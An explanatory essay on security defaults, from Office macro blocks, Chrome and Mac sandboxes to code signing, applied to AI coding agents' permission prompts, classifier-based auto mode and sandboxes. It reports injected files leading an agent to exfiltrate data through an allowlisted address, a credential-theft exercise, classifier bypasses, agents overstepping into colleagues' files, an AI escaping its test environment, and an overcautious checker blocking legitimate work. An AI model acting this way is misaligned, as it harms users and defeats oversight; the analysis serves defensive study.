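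Microsoft decided in October 2021 to block an old type of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 to do the same for VBA, the main type, in files from the internet. Office identifies these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to them. The new warning had no enable button, so users who needed a macro had to take extra steps to unblock it.

According to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022), the security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by two thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, their use of Windows shortcut files rose 1,675 percent, and campaigns using container files, which hold other files, rose 175 percent.

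Both substitutes avoided the block. A shortcut normally opens a program, but it can also carry a command that downloads malware without a macro. A container could get a file past the Mark of the Web because Windows labeled the container but did not always label the files inside. Proofpoint saw 15 groups using ISO disc images, one type of container, and more than half of them had started since January.

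This is the clearest case of displacement, but the block may still have been useful. Shortcut attacks had been rare, so even after a huge percentage increase, there could have been fewer of them than the macro attacks they replaced. The percentages alone don't show whether the total fell. Attackers had to rebuild methods they had used for years, and many started before the block had reached most users.

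In July 2022, after a few months of complaints from some customers, Microsoft rolled back the VBA block, a safe default that had taken 27 years to arrive. A spreadsheet from a supplier can carry the same mark as one from a criminal, so the block also stopped legitimate work. Security experts protested, and Microsoft restored the block within weeks.

### Claude Code's 93 percent

Claude Code started out with prompts like Vista's, but showed more of them. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was reasonable because most users were developers who could read the commands. But according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved about 93 percent of prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent.

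The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A long shell command in the middle of a task is much harder to judge and usually turns out to be harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they supervised the agent in another way, by interrupting it more often while it was working.

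Many developers turned off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or turned off Claude Code's prompts for shell commands. OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff with Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything that can be written in Python. One employee had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

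A sandbox makes most of these questions unnecessary. Anthropic released one for Claude Code's shell commands in October 2025, and *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) cites approval fatigue as a reason. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files in the project folder without asking, but it can't change files elsewhere or contact unapproved addresses. The user is asked only when the agent tries to cross one of those limits, and the number of prompts fell by 84 percent.

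Anthropic did not want to rely on permission prompts at all for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Its engineers gave the example of a one-line command that deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders, which a programmer can read but an accountant shouldn't have to. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that could access only the folder the user had chosen.

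### When the question came too late

Claude Code also had a flaw very like Autorun. When a developer first opens a project folder, it shows a prompt asking whether they trust the folder, but it read the project's settings file before showing the prompt. Those settings can include a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. An attacker could therefore put a hook in a shared project, and the command would run when somebody downloaded and opened the project, before they had agreed to anything.

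Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Each fix was to ignore the project's settings until the user accepted the trust prompt.

Autorun and the hook both treated an ordinary act, plugging in a USB stick or opening a folder, as permission to run a stranger's code. Microsoft disabled Autorun for USB sticks, so users no longer had a prompt they could answer wrongly. Anthropic made sure that its trust prompt appeared before the hook could run, but a developer who clicks "trust" out of habit can still let the hook run. Removing hooks altogether would have been more disruptive, because programmers use them for routine jobs such as checking code.

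Another restriction in Claude Code is closer to the Autorun change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings can no longer start a session in either of the two modes that skip most prompts. If somebody puts such a setting in a shared project, it has no effect, even if the user doesn't notice it.

Anthropic also had the advantage of learning about its flaws early, through reports to its disclosure program, whereas Microsoft changed Autorun only after worms had exploited it for years.

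### A second model takes over the clicking

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the sequence:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends very broad rules, like the one for Python.
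2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review them later.
3. Everything else goes to the second model, the classifier, which gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning it through.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

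The second look makes the system much more convenient by letting through most of the harmless actions that the quick check would block. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4 percent.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the results of the tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, it also lacks useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" on a shared computer, the classifier can't look up whose job that is.

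OpenAI's version, Auto-review, decides whether Codex may take actions outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would all have interrupted a user under the old system. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found another way in four of the rejected cases and had to ask the user in the other three.

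How much these checkers miss depends enormously on the test:

| Who reported it | What the checker had to stop | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial cases of Codex overstepping | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
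| Anthropic, August 2026 | Attacks devised by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than the testers did. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it let through. Both missed the remaining 110. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and users had chosen their own modes.

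Independent researchers got much worse results when they made the requests ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of Claude Code's changes were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. Among the actions it did check, it still missed 70.3 percent of those that went too far.

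*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks in November to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of project tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker allows it. Claude Code's checker allowed 54 percent of such actions, Qwen Code's 80 percent and Codex's 93 percent. None of the three was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

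These figures should be read generously, because 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker had access to those rules, although a cautious one could have requested clarification. But real users often leave things out of their requests, and a permission prompt at least reached the person who knew whose files they meant, even if they rarely used that knowledge.

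Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that spelled out the limits, and showed the checkers the same actions again:

| Checker | Missed with the original request | Missed with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The checkers' answers vary from run to run, which is why Claude Code's first figure differs from the 54 percent in the original test. The extra sentence also made the checkers block fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

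A more powerful checker helped much less. Switching Claude Code's checker to a stronger model cut its misses from ten to one, but the model did this by refusing to answer whenever it had to reason about an action. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the model also blocked more than half of the legitimate actions in another set of tasks. Codex's checker sometimes approved actions it had identified as unauthorized, because the damage looked limited.

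Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, quoted Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack." In September 2026, The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode through a series of steps that each looked harmless. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode was "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee." Trębacz and colleagues give a similar warning about OpenAI's checker, which testers also misled.

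### What agents ship with now

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code on August 14, 2026. It has since become the starting mode for everyone who uses Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A few actions, such as deleting critical folders, still raise a prompt. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

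| Product | What it may do without asking, by default | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Edit files in the project, and do anything else that the classifier approves | Mostly a second model |
| Codex on the user's computer | Read files, edit those in its workspace and run routine commands there | A sandbox with the network off, and a prompt at its edge |
| Claude Cowork | Run code on the files in the folder the user selected | A virtual machine and a list of approved addresses |

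The Codex row combines OpenAI's documentation with the settings that Trębacz and colleagues described in April. OpenClaw and related agents mostly had only partial sandboxing in the spring.

Whether auto mode is a safe default depends on what it replaces. It is a large improvement for the quarter of sessions that ran with no checks. The experiment suggests that few developers read every command, but for those who did, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" in March. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

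The first test of a hardened platform is whether it enforces a limit around the agent. Auto mode does not meet it, because its classifier may well stop an agent from sending a file to an unknown address but will sometimes let one through. Codex blocks the connection itself, but by default it restricts only where the agent can write, not where it can read, so it meets only half of the test.

Cowork comes closest, because the code it runs can't see files outside the chosen folder and the virtual machine limits which addresses it can reach. But Anthropic has moved local connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the user's computer. It now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install, which on a PC usually runs with the user's full permissions.

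## How sandboxes spread from browsers and phones to agents

A connector that runs outside Cowork's virtual machine gets the user's full permissions because an ordinary access check depends only on who the user is. A sandbox also checks which program is making the request. Anna can open her tax return, but a photo editor she runs in a sandbox can't, unless someone has given it access to that file.

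### How a sandbox turns down a request

The developer of a sandboxed Mac app declares in advance what the app needs, such as using the microphone or opening outgoing network connections. Apple calls each declared need an entitlement and documents about 50 of them, according to *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019). When the app starts, macOS turns the app's entitlements into a profile. Each time the app tries to open a file or send data, the macOS kernel checks the request against the profile and either grants it or returns an error.

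Google's Chrome browser instead runs its riskiest part with almost no rights. That part has to send every request for a file or a web page to a more trusted part, which can refuse it.

Sandboxes for agents often handle the network separately. They send all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist of approved addresses. This is a form of egress control, a rule enforced outside a program that limits where it may send data. It supplies what access lists lacked when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about confinement in 1975. The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out sensitive files, and that an agent that can write anywhere could tamper with the system to regain network access.

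No sandbox can check whether a program uses its permissions for the right purpose. Blochberger and colleagues give the example of a messaging app that has access to the user's contacts and secretly uploads them. Apple's documentation excludes deliberately malicious apps from the threats its Mac sandbox is meant to handle.

### Java applets

Sun Microsystems brought sandboxes to a mass audience in 1995 with Java applets, small programs that a web page could load and start automatically. With the user's full permissions, an applet from any site a person visited could have read their files. Sun therefore blocked applets from reading or writing files on the computer and let them open network connections only to the server they came from.

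These limits suited animations and simple games, but not programs such as word processors, which need to open and save documents. In 1997 Sun began letting developers sign their applets, and a signed applet could get full access if the user trusted its publisher. Developers who needed more access could now get out of the sandbox, but users had to answer another prompt, which they could approve without much thought.

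The sandbox was also only as secure as the Java runtime, the program that ran the applets. The runtime had the user's full rights, so a bug in it could give an applet those rights. Researchers at Princeton found such bugs in early 1996, and by the early 2010s the Java plug-in was one of attackers' favorite ways into a PC.

### Chrome puts the web in a box

Ordinary web pages had become just as dangerous. A browser has to interpret text, images and scripts from strangers, and most browsers did all of this in one program with the user's full rights. A bug in the image decoder could let an attacker install malware on the computer of anyone who opened a page with a malicious image. Internet Explorer 7 on Vista could stop such an attacker from changing the user's files, but not from reading them.

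Chrome, which Google released in September 2008, splits its work between a rendering engine and a browser process. The rendering engine interprets pages, runs scripts and decodes images inside a sandbox. The browser process holds saved passwords, uses the network and writes to disk. Three of Chrome's designers, Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008), compared the browser process to a supervisor that double-checks the rendering engine's behavior.

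On Windows, the rendering engine runs with a token that fails almost every access check. To load a page, it sends the address to the browser process, which fetches ordinary web addresses but refuses most requests for files on the computer. When a user uploads a photo, the browser process opens the file picker and treats the user's choice as permission to upload only that file, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt. The sandbox had less control over files on USB sticks that used FAT, because FAT still had no list of who could read a file.

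To estimate how much this would help, Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, went through the security flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. For each one they worked out which part of Chrome would have contained it:

| | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run any code |
|---|---|---|
| In the rendering engine | 87 | 38 |
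| In the browser process | 33 | 11 |
| Unclear | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

The most serious flaws let an attacker run any code. The sandbox would have contained the 38 of these that were in the rendering engine, about 70 percent of the total. Moving more of the browser into the sandbox would have added little protection, because eight of the 11 serious flaws in the browser process came from passing unchecked input to the operating system, and some part of the browser has to deal with the operating system.

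The three worked for Google, and they counted flaws in other companies' browsers rather than attacks on their own. They also assumed in their estimate that the sandbox itself holds. But they published the count with its weaknesses, which is more than most vendors offered for a new security feature.

The split required almost no work from web developers, because Google had made compatibility a condition of the design. Its engineers visited the 500 most popular sites and fixed whatever didn't work. To preserve compatibility, they also left plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, since the plug-ins' makers had never written them to run with less.

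Chrome's sandbox also did little to protect one website from another. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could still act as the user on any site. Before the first public release, the designers found a flaw that let a malicious page make the rendering engine request material from elsewhere. The browser process blocked requests for files on the computer, but it fetched web addresses as usual, including those of other sites. The designers were mainly trying to prevent malware and file theft, and Chrome did not separate sites by default until 2018. If an agent has access to somebody's mail and bank accounts, an attacker could do much more harm through those accounts than through the files on the computer.

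### The iPhone started strict and the Mac could not

The iPhone had no outside apps when it went on sale in 2007, so Apple could restrict what apps did without breaking existing ones. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, said that October that opening the phone to developers would take months, partly because Apple wanted to protect users from viruses and attacks on their privacy. When the App Store opened in July 2008, each app ran in a sandbox with its own files and could not read another app's data, so developers could not write the file managers and backup programs that people had on PCs. Developers accepted this limit because Apple's store was the only official way onto the phone.

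On the Mac, Apple had to consider decades of existing software. It added a sandbox in 2007, but developers could configure it only in an undocumented language, and Apple used it almost exclusively for parts of the system. In 2011, Apple released a version for outside developers. It began requiring sandboxing for apps in the Mac App Store on June 1, 2012, and still does, according to Apple's *App Sandbox*. Developers could still sell unsandboxed Mac software elsewhere.

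Some developers had to leave the Mac App Store because of its sandbox rules. TextExpander replaces short abbreviations with longer text in any program, so it has to watch everything the user types, which the rules forbid. iMore's *The Mac App Store and the trouble with sandboxing* describes how Smile, which makes TextExpander, left the store. Smile no longer had to pay Apple 30 percent of its sales, but it lost customers who looked for software only there.

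To measure the effect of the requirement, Blochberger and colleagues downloaded 8,366 free apps from Apple's store and 4,672 from MacUpdate, an independent download site, then started each one and checked whether its sandbox was active. It was active in more than 94 percent of the store's apps but less than 11 percent of those from MacUpdate. Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study about five years later in *R+R* and found over 15 percent more of the MacUpdate apps properly sandboxed. Even if the increase was in percentage points, most of those apps probably still ran without a sandbox.

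### Windows store apps

In October 2012, Microsoft released Windows 8 with a store whose apps ran in a sandbox called AppContainer. Developers had to write these apps with a new set of tools. Ordinary Windows programs still ran without a sandbox.

Many developers ignored the store. Nearly five years later, Redmond Magazine (2017) found no official Google or Apple apps in it, and Amazon had withdrawn its Kindle app instead of updating it. When a company made both kinds of program, the store version had far fewer features, according to Computerworld's *It’s time for Microsoft to kill the Microsoft Store*. Store apps also didn't run on the older versions of Windows that many people still used.

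It is hard to say how much the sandbox contributed to this. Nine months after Windows 10 came out, Petri listed technical limits, the sandbox and developers' lack of interest as possible causes. TechRadar's *Could the death of UWP apps spell the end* puts more weight on the failure of Windows Phone, since part of the new apps' appeal was that they would also run on phones. The Mac store had roughly 33,000 apps by the time of the 2019 study, which suggests that a sandbox alone doesn't drive developers away. But a Mac developer could add a sandbox to an existing app, while a Windows developer had to rewrite much of the program for customers who were happy with the old one.

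Microsoft eventually got more apps into its store by dropping the sandbox requirement. It let developers submit ordinary Windows programs, which could keep the user's full permissions.

A new platform can require a sandbox from the start, because no existing software depends on running without one. An older platform has to make the sandbox nearly invisible, as Chrome did for websites, or offer developers enough benefit to justify adapting their software. Agent platforms are new, which should make sandboxing easier, but many agents start by running older programs that may not work inside a sandbox.

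### Why Codex needed its own Windows sandbox

A coding agent constantly uses tools such as Git, which tracks changes to code, and Python. Their authors wrote them for people with full access to their own machines. In September 2025, OpenAI's Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users could either approve nearly every command or let it do anything. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why the protections already in Windows didn't fit:

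- AppContainer works for apps that know in advance what they need. Codex may run almost any tool a developer has installed.
- Windows Sandbox provides a separate, disposable desktop. Codex has to work on the developer's real files with the developer's real tools, and home editions of Windows don't include the feature anyway.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the project folder as less trusted, which would have opened it to every other less trusted program on the machine.

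OpenAI's engineers built their own sandbox for Windows. In the first version, Windows checked each attempt to write a file against both the user's permissions and those of an identity that existed only for the sandbox. This worked for files, but the network limits only made common tools fail when they tried to connect, so a program with its own networking code could bypass them.

The engineers had wanted to avoid asking for administrator rights, but they gave that up to block network access properly. Codex now creates two extra Windows accounts during setup and runs commands under them, and Windows Firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them (InfoQ, June 2026). This design resembles the proposal to treat an agent as another person on the computer, although these accounts can still read most of the user's files. It also uses Windows Firewall to block outgoing traffic, which the SP2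 version did not do in 2004.

### Three places to put the boundary

Agent companies mostly choose among three designs. A container on the provider's server keeps the agent's code off the user's computer. An operating-system sandbox runs the code on the user's computer but limits what it can access. A local virtual machine also runs on the user's computer, with its own operating system and files.

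| Design | What the agent's code can reach | What enforces the limit | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server container, as in claude.ai | Temporary files on the server | The provider's systems | The agent can't use the user's own files and tools |
| Operating-system sandbox, as in Codex | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and any approved addresses | The user's operating system | Some tools don't work inside it, so people make exceptions |
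| Local virtual machine, as in Cowork | The chosen folder and approved addresses | The software that runs the virtual machine | It may fail to start, and company security software can't see inside |

The container is the easiest to make strict. When Claude runs code in claude.ai, the files disappear at the end of the session. The cloud version of Codex works in two phases, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The container can use the network while it installs the software for a task. Codex then deletes any stored passwords and keys, and by default the agent works offline. The main drawback is that many people want an agent precisely because it can work with what is on their computer.

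The default matters most with an operating-system sandbox. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its normal mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026, a year after its release, and did not work on native Windows. When turned on, it covers only shell commands. Anthropic's documentation lists the built-in file and web tools, local connectors and hooks among the things that run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed another setting. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and in auto mode the classifier decides whether it can.

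Each exception has a practical reason, since a developer whose build fails because of the sandbox may well turn it off entirely. But the exceptions also give attackers a target. Anthropic's own engineers note that a persuasive injected prompt or a click from a tired user can get a command to run unsandboxed.

The first version of Cowork had no such exceptions, because nothing outside the virtual machine was designed to let the agent out. The user's passwords stayed in the computer's own store. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Claude couldn't help fix the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. Companies also complained that the virtual machine hid Claude's activity from their attack-detection software. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

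Speed matters too, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) puts startup time at about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, 100 for a small virtual machine, 30 for a common Linux sandbox and 6 for the authors' own tool, also called Sandlock. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each command would add nine seconds of waiting every minute, though a product that keeps one container running has to start it only once.

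### How files left through an approved address

Cowork's virtual machine could send data only to approved addresses. These had to include api.anthropic.com, because Cowork uses Anthropic's service to run the model. An outside researcher showed that access to this address was enough to get files out.

In the researcher's test, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on its allowlist. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

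The server on the allowlist runs models, but it also stores files for anyone with an account. By approving its address, Anthropic had approved every function for every account. A company that lets an employee send payments only through one bank has the same problem, because thieves can have accounts there too. Anthropic now calls an allowlist entry a "capability grant", meaning it gives the agent every function available at the address.

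To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to its service only if they carry that machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer.

Other approved addresses pose the same problem. Anthropic warned in its 2025 documentation for Claude Code that allowing a broad domain such as github.com could let data out, since anyone can have a GitHub account. Wang and Zheng propose narrower rules that also cover the type of request and the part of the site, so that an agent could download a package but not upload anything. To apply such a rule to encrypted traffic, the sandbox has to decrypt the request. The decrypting program then joins the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly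 for it to be secure. In Cowork, the custom proxy failed, while the standard virtual machine software held up.

Egress controls have gaps, but they can work when the model's judgment fails. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code what looked like routine setup instructions, which included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so there was little to mark them as malicious. A block on unapproved addresses would have stopped the transfer even when Claude attempted it.

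### How many people use a sandbox?

The best available figure on how many people sandbox their coding agents comes from a small survey. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, questioned 80 people while developing a sandbox for coding agents on the Mac. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38 percent) were running them in a sandbox or another isolated environment, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never done so.

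Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and a course at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary developers, as Prasakis expects. But seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was enough. Counting them would raise the total to 33 of 68, or nearly half. Some Codex users may also have been using its default sandbox without knowing it. So the survey is better evidence of how many people set up a sandbox themselves than of how many have one.

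Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and only four had found it too difficult. Current and former users most often complained about having to set up their tools again, getting the network to work and sharing files with the rest of the computer. Better software could fix those problems, but it wouldn't help the 21 people who had never considered a sandbox. They would get one only if it were on by default, much as most home users got a firewall from SP2.

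### What a sandbox leaves open

Sandboxes for agents also have to stop the agent itself from trying to break out, whereas few PC programs ever tried to unless an attacker had written them to. Prasakis cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system found and exploited a chain of flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Some researchers want to split agents up, much as Chrome's designers split the browser. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested enforced their file rules with the same privileges they used to process outside text, so an attacker who took over that part of the agent could also get at the rules. Wang and Zheng go further and divide the task itself. In the office-move example, one stage could read the newsletter and write the summary with no network access, while another could use the network but never see the newsletter.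 The footer could still lead the agent to add a haiku, but the stage that read it could not send an invoice to a stranger. Tasks are harder to divide this way when the agent has to read a message and then reply to it.

Anthropic's engineers also want agents to have their own identities. Cowork's virtual machine already gets a separate token for each session, with fewer rights than the user's login, and an administrator can cancel the token without locking the user out. Most connectors still use the user's credentials, so a mail service can't distinguish the agent's requests from the user's.

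## What code signing and app stores can and cannot vouch for

A sandbox limits what a program can do while it runs. Before that, code signing shows who made the program, and app stores control which programs reach the machine. These checks matter most for software that runs without a sandbox, including most Windows programs and many connectors. They also matter for skills, which often come from strangers and which agents follow using their users' permissions.

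### How a signature works

Suppose the company behind Anna's photo editor wants to let her computer confirm where the installer came from.

1. The company runs the installer through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash.
2. It signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the company should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
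3. A certificate authority, a business that verifies identities, issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to the company. The company ships the certificate and the signature with the installer.
4. Anna's computer calculates the hash of the file it received and checks the signature against it. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority Windows already trusts.
5. If somebody steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate by adding it to a public list. This protects only computers that check the list.

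A valid signature shows that someone with the company's private key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the company is honest, that the program has no security flaws, or that only the company can use its key. It also doesn't cover anything the program downloads later.

### Authenticode and driver signing

Microsoft brought code signing to home users in 1996, when it introduced Authenticode in Internet Explorer 3. The browser used it for ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could install. Sun kept Java applets in a sandbox, but ActiveX controls ran with the user's full rights, so the main protection was a prompt that named the publisher.

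That year a programmer named Fred McLain wrote a control called Internet Exploder, which shut down Windows 95, and signed it with a genuine certificate from the authority VeriSign. The signature correctly identified McLain, and VeriSign revoked the certificate. But a publisher's name is mostly useful for identifying who was responsible after the damage is done.

The name on a signing certificate was sometimes wrong. In January 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor. It revoked them, but the certificates didn't include the address of the revocation list, so browsers couldn't check whether they had been revoked. Microsoft had to release a Windows update that rejected both certificates.

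The 64-bit edition of Vista, which reached home users in 2007, refused to load unsigned drivers. A driver lets Windows work with a piece of hardware, and it usually runs inside the core of the operating system, where access checks can't contain it. Microsoft could require signatures because 32-bit drivers didn't work on 64-bit Windows, so manufacturers already had to produce new ones. It was less strict with the 32-bit edition, which had many old drivers.

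Attackers got around Windows' driver-signing requirement by installing an old signed driver from a respectable manufacturer, then exploiting a flaw in it to get into the core of Windows. The signature is valid because the manufacturer did publish the driver. Microsoft keeps a blocklist of such drivers, but it turned the list on by default for Windows 11 only in 2022, 15 years after 64-bit Vista began requiring signatures. In 2021, Microsoft itself signed a malicious driver called Netfilter, which its author had submitted through the normal approval program.

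### Flashback, Gatekeeper and notarization

Mac users had less experience with malware until Flashback, which first appeared in 2011 disguised as an installer for Adobe's Flash Player. Later versions exploited a flaw in Java and could infect a Mac whose owner merely visited a web page. Oracle, which owned Java, fixed the flaw in February 2012, but Apple distributed its own version of Java for the Mac and took another seven weeks to release the fix. In April, the Russian security company Doctor Web estimated that Flashback had infected about 600,000 Macs.

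Apple released Gatekeeper that July. By default, it let people open downloaded programs only if they came from the Mac App Store or were signed by a developer registered with Apple. Apple had announced Gatekeeper in February, before anyone knew how far Flashback had spread, but the outbreak probably made the new default easier to defend. Gatekeeper would have stopped an unsigned fake installer, but it was not designed to stop code that got in through the Java flaw.

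Apple knew from registration who had signed a program, but not what the program did. So it added notarization, in which developers upload each program for an automated malware scan before distributing it. Since macOS Catalina in 2019, Macs have by default blocked newly built programs from outside the App Store that haven't passed the scan.

In August 2020, researchers found that Apple had notarized Shlayer, common Mac adware that posed as a Flash update. Apple revoked the certificate, but within days the attackers were distributing newly notarized copies. Apple had failed to recognize the malware when notarizing it, but notarization let the company quickly block each reported copy.

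### Stuxnet and other signed malware

Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges, included drivers signed with a valid certificate belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. After researchers discovered the worm in 2010, VeriSign revoked the certificate. Within days another driver turned up, signed with the certificate of JMicron, a company with offices in the same business park. The attackers had almost certainly stolen both private keys. Stuxnet ran only on 32-bit Windows, which didn't require signed drivers, so the signatures probably served mainly to avoid suspicion.

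Ordinary criminals did the same. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș examined 325 malware samples that carried signatures. Of these, 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Authorities had revoked only 27 of the certificates. The other 136 samples had malformed signatures, such as one copied from a legitimate program. Windows can tell that a copied signature doesn't match the file, but 34 antivirus products still detected malware less often, to varying degrees, when it carried one.

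The researchers looked for signed malware, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how common it is. About three quarters of the abused certificates had still not been revoked, which shows how slow revocation can be.

### What a store adds

Beyond code signing, an app store lets its operator review apps before publication, require developers to identify themselves, send all updates through one channel, and remove apps from sale or from people's devices.

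Google opened Android Market, the predecessor of Google Play, in 2008 and at first did little to review its apps. In March 2011 researchers found malware called DroidDream in more than 50 of them, and it had reached roughly 260,000 devices. Google removed the apps from the store, then deleted them remotely from the devices. A PC maker in 2003 had no comparable way to delete the Blaster worm. In February 2012 Google announced that it was scanning the store's apps automatically.

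Google's figures suggest that its store is much safer than the alternatives. In its Android security report for 2018, Google reported potentially harmful apps on 0.08 percent of devices that installed apps only from Google Play, and a rate eight times as high on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. But Google runs the store, decides which apps count as harmful and benefits if people keep using it. People who look elsewhere for apps may also take more risks, for example by installing pirated games.

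*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) used data from a security company, not Google, covering 12 million Android devices. It counted both malware and less harmful programs, such as aggressive adware, as unwanted apps. Google Play accounted for 87 percent of all app installs and 67 percent of unwanted installs. Other app stores accounted for 5.7 percent of all installs but more than 10 percent of unwanted ones. An app installed from one of these stores was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. This supports Google's claim, but the gap is much smaller. Most unwanted apps still came from Google Play because most people get their apps there.

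Review can also miss malicious code added in an update. A screen recorder called iRecorder entered Google Play in September 2021 with no malicious code. About eleven months later, when its clean record gave users reason to trust it, an update let it record through the phone's microphone and upload the audio. The app had more than 50,000 installs when the security company ESET reported it in 2023 and Google removed it.

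### Security and the 30 percent commission

Store operators also make money from the control that lets them review apps. Apple's standard commission on digital sales has been 30 percent. In 2020 Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its control of iPhone apps. At the 2021 trial, Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable, and argued that allowing apps from outside Apple's store would make the iPhone less safe.

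The Android figures give Apple's argument some support, but Apple was using it to defend a very profitable business. On the Mac, Apple provides some of the protection without taking a commission. It notarizes programs sold outside its store, knows who signed them and can block them later. The Mac App Store adds human review and a compulsory sandbox. A company can sincerely want both the safety and the income, so we can't tell from its rules alone which mattered more.

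### npm tightened up after each theft

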